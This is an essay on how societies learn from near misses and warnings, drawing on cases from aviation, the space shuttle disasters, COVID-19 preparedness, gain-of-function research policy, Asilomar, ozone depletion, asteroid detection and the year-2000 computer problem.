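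Madsen said in The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) that airlines still pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that they may be overlooking "benign" ones. However, companies cannot investigate every small irregularity in equal depth, and the obvious dangers may have been more informative.

In 1974 the warning had not reached the people who needed it, but the FAA had both a warning and data before a collision over Washington on 29 January 2025. An army helicopter hit an airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. After a near miss at the same place in 2013, an internal working group had recommended changing a helicopter route, but the FAA did not do so, according to an account of the NTSB's findings by Starling Insights, a publication on risk and culture in organizations.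 The NTSB counted 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

### Challenger, Columbia and normalization of deviance

While NASA was collecting reports of other people's near misses, it misread several in its own space shuttle program. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would never reach the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned part of one. They investigated and decided that the ring was thick enough to withstand the damage and that a second ring would hold if the first failed. The damage recurred on later flights, and each safe return made it look more acceptable.

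In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually widen their idea of acceptable risk and come to treat departures from what they expected as normal. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to meet a schedule. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters advised against launching in unusually cold weather. Managers found their incomplete temperature data unconvincing and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

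The shuttle's record before the Challenger accident could not have justified much confidence. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, but that is only enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk of disaster above about 12% per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that some managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

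NASA redesigned the joints, and they did not fail again. But insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank since the earliest flights, although the original requirements did not allow anything to hit the spacecraft. Because the shuttles kept coming home, managers began to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece struck Columbia's wing during launch, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. The investigators found that managers had reasoned the same way before the loss of Challenger.

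Normalized deviance is much easier to recognize after an accident. Engineers on any complicated machine accept many small departures from the design, and nearly all of them turn out to be harmless. Feynman suggested that engineers could judge a deviation beforehand by whether they can explain it and say what limits it. If they can, they have a reason to accept it. A run of safe landings shows only that the deviation has not yet caused a disaster. When a shuttle O-ring burned a third of the way through, officials cited a safety factor of three, but the design called for no burning at all, and nobody understood what might make it burn further.

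### Why voters reward relief

Airlines and reactor operators pay at least part of the cost of their own accidents, but elected officials who set budgets for disaster prevention have different incentives. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined American data on natural disasters, government spending and election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars in future damage.

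An official who prepares for a rare disaster will probably have no results to show voters by the next election. A flood with a 5% chance of striking each year has about a 19% chance of striking during a four-year term. For a disaster with a 0.1% annual chance, the figure is 0.4%. Even if the disaster strikes, voters will see the damage that occurred but not the damage the official prevented. Bennear (2014), in *Economic Analysis and Policy Regret*, describes the usual result, in which the public puts little pressure on the government before an extreme event and demands reform after it.

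Some dispute that voters are so short-sighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness, and estimates that each dollar spent on it saves between 4 and 15 dollars. Both findings could be right if people value preparedness when asked about it but seldom notice it when they vote. Relief payments attract publicity and gratitude, but few people notice that a bridge has been strengthened. Officials could then gain support by telling voters what they have done to prepare, but they would still have to persuade them by argument, before a disaster had happened.

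## Have pandemics and laboratory accidents improved preparedness?

Before COVID-19, some governments had prepared for a pandemic mainly because they had recently suffered an epidemic, and others mainly because scientists and planners had advised it. The virus reached nearly all of them within about three months, so their early results allow a rough comparison between learning from experience and learning from analysis.

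### Taiwan and South Korea

SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, reached Taiwan in 2003 and killed dozens of people there. That April, officials hurriedly sealed a Taipei hospital with about a thousand people inside, and the infection kept spreading among them. Afterwards the government set up a national command centre for epidemics, strengthened its quarantine powers and stockpiled masks. Taiwanese officials learned of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and that day they began boarding flights from the city to check passengers.

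In 2015, a traveller returned to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS, another coronavirus disease, and visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the affected hospitals, so people could not avoid them. Parliament later let health officials trace infected people through phone and payment records, and required officials to publish where those people had been. Another reform allowed regulators to approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In late January 2020, when the country had four known COVID-19 cases, officials asked companies to develop tests and approved the first one about a week later.

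In December 2019, South Korean specialists also rehearsed for an outbreak in which a family came home from China with an unknown pneumonia. MERS had given them a reason to take the exercise seriously.

### Exercises in Britain and the United States

In February 2016, almost four years before COVID-19 emerged, British officials held Exercise Alice to discuss how they would handle an outbreak in Britain of MERS, another coronavirus. They asked for studies of quarantine and of South Korea's response to MERS. That October, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with such a pandemic. The government had still not carried out most of the report's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived, partly because it had moved officials to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

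The American exercise came even closer to the event. Crimson Contagion, which the US health department ran from January to August 2019, simulated a pandemic in which tourists brought a new influenza virus back from China and 586,000 Americans died. Participants could not agree which federal agency was in charge and found that the country could not make enough masks and other protective equipment. The draft report is dated October 2019, so officials had only a few months to act on it. But the mask shortage was an older problem, since the government had distributed most of the best masks in the national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced them.

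In October 2019, the first Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries on their ability to deal with epidemics. The United States came first, the United Kingdom second and South Korea ninth. The index did not rank Taiwan.

| | Recent experience | Rank in the 2019 index | Official COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020 | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 2003 | Not ranked | 7 | 0.3 |
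| South Korea | MERS, 2015 | 9 | about 900 | 18 |
| United Kingdom | Mild influenza pandemic, 2009 | 2 | about 75,000 | 1,100 |
| United States | Mild influenza pandemic, 2009 | 1 | about 350,000 | 1,050 |

### How much of the difference came from experience?

Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could control arrivals more easily than most countries. Britain, also an island, made little use of this advantage in early 2020. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS, but it closed its border, imposed a strict lockdown and recorded 25 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. A government could therefore respond very well without experience of an earlier epidemic.

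Experience with SARS was not enough to prepare Canada or China for COVID-19. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, more than in any other country outside Asia. The Canadian government created a national public health agency, and a judge who investigated the outbreak urged officials to take precautions before the science was certain. By the end of 2020, Canada had about 410 COVID-19 deaths per million, far fewer than the United States but more than twenty times as many as South Korea. After SARS, China built a system for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to Beijing, but by most accounts hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local officials and did not use it promptly.

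The ability to carry out a plan matters as well. A comparison of 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 found that preparedness scores did not predict infection rates, but that trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. The preparedness index had ranked the United States highly overall while placing it 175th for access to health care, so a high rank could hide an important weakness. No ranking could predict whether leaders would use the resources they had.

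Taiwan and South Korea were also fortunate that COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus, like the epidemics they remembered. Their governments, like people on flood plains, had prepared for a repeat of the last disaster. Britain's main plan was for influenza and assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. The recent experience of Britain and the United States was the 2009 influenza pandemic, which killed far fewer people than officials had feared. Some governments then faced complaints that they had bought too much vaccine. Anyone who took 2009 as a guide had reason to worry about overreacting.

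Taiwan and South Korea later lost part of their early lead. When Taiwan's first large outbreak began in May 2021, only about 1% of its people had received a vaccine dose, because supplies were short and early success had made vaccination seem less urgent. In March 2022 South Korea recorded more than 600,000 new cases in one day. But most South Koreans had been vaccinated by then, and by the spring of 2023 death rates in both places were still about a quarter of the American and British rates, or less. Their experience probably helped most in the first weeks, when their officials acted on incomplete evidence while officials elsewhere waited for more.

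### What governments did after COVID-19

SARS killed fewer than 800 people worldwide, and within two years countries had agreed on much stronger International Health Regulations, the rules for reporting outbreaks. Countries had been discussing a revision since 1995, and SARS sped it up. COVID-19 killed millions, but the main treaty that followed, the Pandemic Agreement, is still not in force. Members of the World Health Organization adopted it on 20 May 2025, and the organization describes it as legally binding and the first of its kind in the world.

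Countries cannot yet sign or ratify the WHO Pandemic Agreement because they have not finished its annex on sharing viruses. Under the annex, a country that found a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return get fair access to vaccines, tests and medicines. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want companies to be able to use the sequences anonymously. Poorer countries would then have no way of knowing who had used their data, and no guarantee of getting the vaccines.

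Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. WHO's director-general called the annex "the last piece of the puzzle" in a statement reprinted in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Once the annex is adopted, sixty countries must still ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

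The United States will not join the WHO pandemic treaty for now. President Trump ordered a withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, citing its handling of COVID-19 among other reasons, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. WHO lost its largest contributor and cut its budget. After the same pandemic, Trump concluded that WHO had failed, while the treaty's supporters concluded that it needed more authority and money.

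Americans disagreed about public health powers at home too. By September 2021 more than half of the states had passed laws limiting what health officials could do in an emergency, according to a count by Kaiser Health News. South Korea, by contrast, had widened such powers after MERS. Someone who thinks lockdowns and school closures did more harm than good could reasonably support the American laws, but the same laws would also restrict officials facing a much deadlier disease.

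### Does spending follow a cycle of panic and neglect?

A working group set up by the World Bank titled its 2017 report *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*. "Panic and neglect" describes a pattern in which an outbreak frightens governments into spending, the money runs out after the outbreak ends, and trained staff leave and supplies expire before the next one. If this is right, spending should rise after each outbreak and then fall, although the danger remains.

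The United States has provided bursts of emergency money during outbreaks, while its regular funding for preparedness has slowly declined. Congress provided about $7.7 billion for the 2009 influenza pandemic and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014, mostly as one-off sums. The regular grants that help states and cities prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, after the attacks of 2001, to $675 million by 2020. After inflation, that is a fall of about half, and neither outbreak reversed it for long.

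The cycle does not explain every increase. In November 2005, before any pandemic had begun, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and received most of it. He was persuaded by John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, which he had read that summer, and by a small number of deaths in Asia from H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passed from person to person.

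Some preparedness spending has stayed higher since COVID-19. The US national stockpile received $610 million in 2019 and $980 million in 2024, an increase of nearly a third after inflation. But Congress did not fund the White House's much larger proposal, made in September 2021, to spend $65 billion over seven to ten years, including about $24 billion on vaccines. In August 2025 the health department began ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA had provided some of the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines. Officials said that these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections, so the decision reflected a rejection of the technology as well as a loss of interest in preparedness.

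The World Bank and WHO estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad for surveillance, laboratories and other preparations. The Pandemic Fund, which donors created that year to help fill the gap, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. Health aid for all purposes peaked at about $80 billion in 2021 and fell to about $39 billion in 2025. Much of the latest drop came from American cuts to foreign aid in general, even though the timing suggests a cycle of panic and neglect.

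The recommended sum is small beside the possible loss. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. If a pandemic that costly has a 2% chance of starting in any year, the expected loss is $276 billion a year, and an extra $10.5 billion would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 4%. Governments can make this calculation without waiting for another outbreak. However, they cannot use it to identify which preparations would achieve the reduction, and the British and American plans show that preparations can look better on paper than they turn out to be.

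### Laboratory accidents as near misses

Research on dangerous viruses is part of preparedness, but it can also start an outbreak. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza strain that had vanished in 1957 reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It mostly affected people under about twenty, because older people had been exposed to it before. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* explains that the strain's genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, whereas a virus that had been circulating for 27 years would have changed. Somebody had probably kept it in a freezer, and it most likely escaped through a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial.

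Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been an accident, and Western scientists said little in public because they wanted to keep cooperating with them. The laboratory explanation became widely accepted only around 2009. The pandemic therefore did little for laboratory safety at the time, because few people recognized that humans had probably caused it.

Three incidents in US government laboratories in 2014 received far more attention, although nobody fell ill. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have breathed in anthrax bacteria that another CDC laboratory had failed to kill. The CDC also shipped a sample of mild influenza that it had accidentally contaminated with H5N1, and its leaders learned of this only about six weeks after the mistake was discovered. Then workers found vials of live smallpox virus that had been in a cold room at the National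 Institutes of Health (NIH) for decades, although only two laboratories in the world are allowed to keep the virus. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the White House had government laboratories stop work to check their safety and started two reviews of the rules.

Researchers also used past accidents to estimate the risk of a pandemic. In a 2014 article, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby noted that American high-containment laboratories had reported four infected workers in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory each year. They assumed a 5% to 60% chance that a worker infected with an artificially transmissible influenza virus would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory each year. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did such work, replied that his laboratory's extra precautions reduced the risk to less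 than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on accidents with other microbes in other laboratories, while Fouchier's estimate requires every precaution to work almost perfectly, which the accidents at the CDC gave people reason to doubt.

### From the bird flu dispute to a ban

The argument with Fouchier had begun before the accidents. In September 2011 he told a conference in Malta that he had made H5N1 contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka had reached a similar result by another method. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts how a US government advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers. The board feared that someone might use the details to make a weapon, but it later reversed its recommendation. Early in 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted more than eight months,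 according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

Nobody had been hurt, so the dispute was about a possible harm. It led to a 2012 US policy on research that could be misused, and critics continued to press their concerns. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that 56 scientists asked the European Commission in December 2013 for an analysis of the research's risks and benefits. People now call this work gain-of-function research because it gives a microbe new abilities.

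In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that could be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* says this pause was a response to that year's laboratory accidents, but the new rules for universities and other institutions in 2014 were not. The accidents involved careless handling of existing microbes, and none came from the kind of experiment the government paused. Critics of those experiments already had a proposal when the accidents drew attention to laboratories, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. They could also fairly argue that if the CDC made such mistakes, no laboratory should be trusted with a virus that might start a pandemic.

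The pause initially affected 18 projects, but seven soon received exemptions. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such research before funding it, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes. Laboratory safety in general received less lasting attention. Ten years after the accidents, the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found that the United States still had no overarching federal law on laboratory safety.

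| Change in the United States | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Policy on research that could be misused, 2012 | Bird flu dispute |
| Safety checks and two reviews, 2014 | Laboratory accidents |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Laboratory accidents, after three years of dispute |
| Review before funding, December 2017 | Advice that the government sought during the pause |
| Suspensions in 2025 and a ban in 2026 | Long-standing concern, which COVID-19 intensified |

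COVID-19 revived the issue because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think the evidence points to animals. The question remains open, but the suspicion was enough to affect policy. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for it.

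The policy lists seven outcomes, including making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. It bans any experiment that seeks or is substantially likely to produce one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. Earlier rules focused on a list of microbes, but the new ones can apply to any microbe. An independent board must review borderline proposals, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work at institutions that take no federal money, and purely computational research is mostly exempt.

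Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research could prove either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This complaint resembles Wildavsky's argument for learning by trial and error, but an error with a virus built to spread might be impossible to correct.

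A less prominent proposal would deal more directly with what went wrong in 2014. In August 2026 NIH published a draft safety policy to replace guidelines that date from the 1970s. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says the policy would cover all biological hazards, whereas the existing guidelines cover genetically engineered material. NIH's summary of the changes (2026) says institutions would have to report every incident in a high-containment laboratory, including possible exposures. This would produce a fuller record of near misses if laboratory workers believed they could report mistakes safely, as pilots can.

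## When have societies acted on a warning before any disaster?

In the 2011 bird flu dispute, critics won new rules for research although nobody had been harmed. That small case does little to refute John von Neumann's expectation that people would ban dangerous technologies only after disasters had disillusioned them. Larger cases would be stronger evidence that warnings can work by themselves. There are several candidates, but in most of them people had also observed something, even if it was only a reading on a laboratory instrument.

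### Szilard and the secret of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had come to England to escape Nazi persecution, began wondering in 1933 how to release the energy inside atomic nuclei. He realized that if a nucleus hit by one particle gave off two, each of these could hit another nucleus, and the reaction would spread and release enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that Britain's leading physicists received him coolly. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Some also suspected that he wanted money from the patent.

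News of the discovery of uranium fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939 and made his fear much more plausible. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

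By mid-March, teams in New York and Paris had found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which a chain reaction would need. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists send their papers to journals, to prove who had discovered something first, but delay printing. Within a few weeks they won over two prominent British physicists, a laboratory in Washington and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr. Only the French team, led by Frédéric Joliot, refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team feared that rivals would publish first, leaving the team struggling to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. A mistaken news release had also led them to believe that Americans had already published the main result.

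Leo Szilard's plan to keep fission research secret failed because one group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, refused to take part. In April 1939 the group published its estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

A year later, self-censorship of fission research succeeded in the United States. In the spring of 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would suit a reactor. That June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors, through a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, to send him every paper on fission before printing it. Within weeks physicists had imposed complete censorship on themselves, without any government order. The scientific basis for the warning had hardly changed, but German troops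 were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan also needed only American cooperation, and Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would lose little credit.

German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more doubtful. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard was trying to keep the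 bomb from Hitler, not to prevent it altogether. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein had alerted President Roosevelt that such a weapon was feasible.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The scientist Robert Pollack objected that this might be dangerous. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) traces much of the alarm to experiments that two of Berg's graduate students planned.

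In 1973 a new method made it far easier to produce recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. In July 1974 the Academy's committee, led by Paul Berg, called for a voluntary halt to some types of experiment. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with rules that required stricter containment for more dangerous experiments and prohibited a few. The National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of its funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

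Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone appears to have observed the halt on certain recombinant DNA experiments, including scientists who thought it unnecessary, even though nobody had the power to enforce it and it delayed valuable research by more than half a year. No one had fallen ill, and scientists commonly called the risks speculative. But the feared experiments were specific and imminent, and Berg's laboratory had already made one of the molecules that worried people.

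Scientists had other reasons to cooperate besides concern for public health. On the last night at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold them liable if their work harmed anyone, which frightened many of them. According to Michigan Public (2025), the lawyers also warned that others would step in if scientists did not take the lead. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks participants accepted the rules because they feared harsher ones from the federal government.

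The danger turned out to be close to nonexistent, so nobody can say whether the precautions would have worked. In Grace's example of how they might have failed, a dangerous organism would escape about once a month, and better procedures halve that rate. The procedures prevent half of the harm if each escape causes a stomach ache, but if the first escape destroys civilization, they only delay that by about a month. The bacteria that scientists had weakened to keep them from surviving outside a laboratory also proved hardier than expected.

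Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha later argued in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the scientists at the meeting mainly considered accidental escape, the hazard they knew how to manage. They excluded ethics and biological weapons and did not discuss the release of engineered crops, which later caused bitter disputes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. Cobb adds that Stanford and another university had secretly sought a patent on a key technique, which would have made the scientists look self-serving had it become known. Members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme.

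These criticisms matter more to whether Asilomar is a good model for governing science than to whether people acted on a warning, which they plainly did. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) finds that the local rules around Boston that grew out of the debate helped the biotechnology industry operate there. Caution harmed the field less than some scientists had feared.

### Ozone before and after the hole

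Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in spray cans and refrigerators because they are neither poisonous nor flammable and react with almost nothing. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made them dangerous.

1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light.
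2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which has three, and leaves ordinary oxygen.
4. The chlorine then loses the oxygen it took to another loose oxygen atom, and is free to attack more ozone.

A single chlorine atom could destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules. Chemists had studied the reactions in laboratories, and James Lovelock had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, but no one had observed any thinning of the ozone layer.

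Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays within a year or two. The United States banned most of them in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps around the same time. These bans are the clearest counterexample to von Neumann's claim, because governments restricted a profitable product based on a theory that was four years old. The bans were also easy, since manufacturers could switch to pumps or other propellants that were often cheaper.

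CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and electronics, and progress slowed. Predictions of ozone loss also became less alarming. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of about 16%, but by 1984 it expected only 2% to 4%. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs.

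In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* gives the usual account that the discovery of this "hole" spurred world leaders to act, but notes that the Vienna Convention had prepared the way two months earlier. Formal talks on limiting CFCs began in December 1986. In September 1987 about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their CFC use by the end of the century.

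Richard Benedick (2005), who had led the American negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, told the US Senate that the Antarctic ozone hole had much less influence on the talks than people assume. Most scientists considered it an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have natural causes. The models predicted no worldwide ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. By his account, governments agreed to the treaty because they expected growing emissions to deplete the ozone layer eventually.

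Economic arguments were important too. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes how the president's Council of Economic Advisers influenced a divided cabinet by calculating that preventing deaths from skin cancer would be worth far more than controls on CFCs would cost. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them.

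Benedick had reason to emphasize diplomacy, since it was his own work, and delegates who publicly set the hole aside could still have been uneasy about it. The order of events partly supports him, because the theory, the aerosol bans and the Vienna Convention all came before the hole was reported. The hole's influence is much clearer after 1987. Scientific American's *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb* describes how David Fahey and other scientists flew a NASA aircraft into the hole that year to test competing theories of its cause. By March 1988 scientists had shown that CFCs caused it, and Benedick writes that governments then moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and two years later richer countries brought the date forward to 1996.

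The first version of the Montreal Protocol would not have saved the ozone layer. In Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn't The Political Football* (2017), Fahey compares it to a brake pedal that would slow a car only slightly before it crashed. Countries adopted a weak treaty on the basis of argument, but they could revise it, and direct evidence of damage later persuaded them to make it strong enough.

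### Watching for asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out contained unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal rare on the Earth's surface but common in asteroids. They concluded that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had struck the Earth. Geologists already knew that impacts were possible. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk* records that Eugene Shoemaker proved in 1960 that some of the Earth's craters were made by impacts rather than geological activity. But the worst that people had experienced was the 1908 explosion over an almost empty part of Siberia.

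Astronomers then had to persuade mainly NASA and a few committees of Congress. In 1992 a NASA report proposed a network of telescopes, costing roughly $50 million, to find most asteroids wider than a kilometre, which could threaten civilization. Congress did not fund it. In July 1994, astronomers watched live as more than twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter, leaving dark marks as large as the Earth. That same week a committee of the House of Representatives told NASA to plan a search. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre within ten years, and it did so a little late. None of the objects found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

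This warning was about something people could look for and count, unlike most warnings of catastrophe. The comet added proof that large impacts still happen, without harming anyone on Earth. It also came when a plan was ready, which is a condition for action in Kingdon's account of policy windows.

Governments were already working on asteroid defence before 15 February 2013, when an undetected asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded above Chelyabinsk in Russia and broken glass injured some 1,500 people. NASA's spending on the search for asteroids had risen from about $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012, and a United Nations group had spent years designing an international warning network. Spending doubled again by 2014, so Chelyabinsk probably sped up an existing policy, although writers often credit it with making governments take asteroid defence seriously. Even after Chelyabinsk,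 Congress did not fund everything it had asked for. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90% of objects wider than 140 metres by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half.

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken just under twelve hours, by about 33 minutes. The mission cost around $325 million. It was a trial in Wildavsky's sense, on an object that could not hurt anyone if the experiment went wrong.

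The warning network had its first serious use when astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. The asteroid was about 60 metres wide, enough to devastate a city, and might hit the Earth in December 2032. Governments and space agencies had already agreed to issue a notice if the chance of such an impact passed 1%, which it did within about a month. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell almost to zero within a week.

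Such a rise and fall is normal, as a simplified calculation shows. Astronomers cannot predict exactly where an asteroid will be years ahead, but suppose its possible positions lie along a line and are all equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If the line is 1.27 million kilometres long and the Earth lies on it, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If further observations shorten the line so that the Earth is outside it, the chance falls to zero. This doesn't make the earlier estimate wrong, since about 97 of every 100 asteroids with a 3% chance of hitting will miss.

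The threshold was already in place, so nobody had to persuade a government that 1% justified a response. But observing an asteroid with telescopes is inexpensive, and the case did not show whether governments would have paid to deflect it.

### The year-2000 problem

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about this in print in 1971. Few organizations acted for more than twenty years, partly because they expected to replace their programs long before 2000. Peter de Jager's article *Doomsday 2000* (1993) in the trade newspaper *Computerworld* brought the problem to managers' attention, and most of the repair work followed in the second half of the 1990s. Estimates of worldwide spending range from about $300 billion to $600 billion.

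The warning about the Year 2000 bug rested partly on observed failures, even though no one had lived through the turn of a century with computers. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. Some systems failed early because they had to handle future dates. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of his cash registers, which crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000.

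Very little went wrong because of the Y2K bug on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon could not process images from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Many people concluded that the warnings about the bug had been a hoax.

A quiet outcome is very weak evidence that the danger was imaginary. Suppose someone thinks the danger was equally likely to be serious or imaginary, and that repairs had a 95% chance of preventing a serious disaster. The chance of a quiet outcome is then 95% if the danger was serious and 100% if it was imaginary. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the danger was serious should fall only from 50% to about 49%. The more effective people expect prevention to be, the weaker this evidence is.

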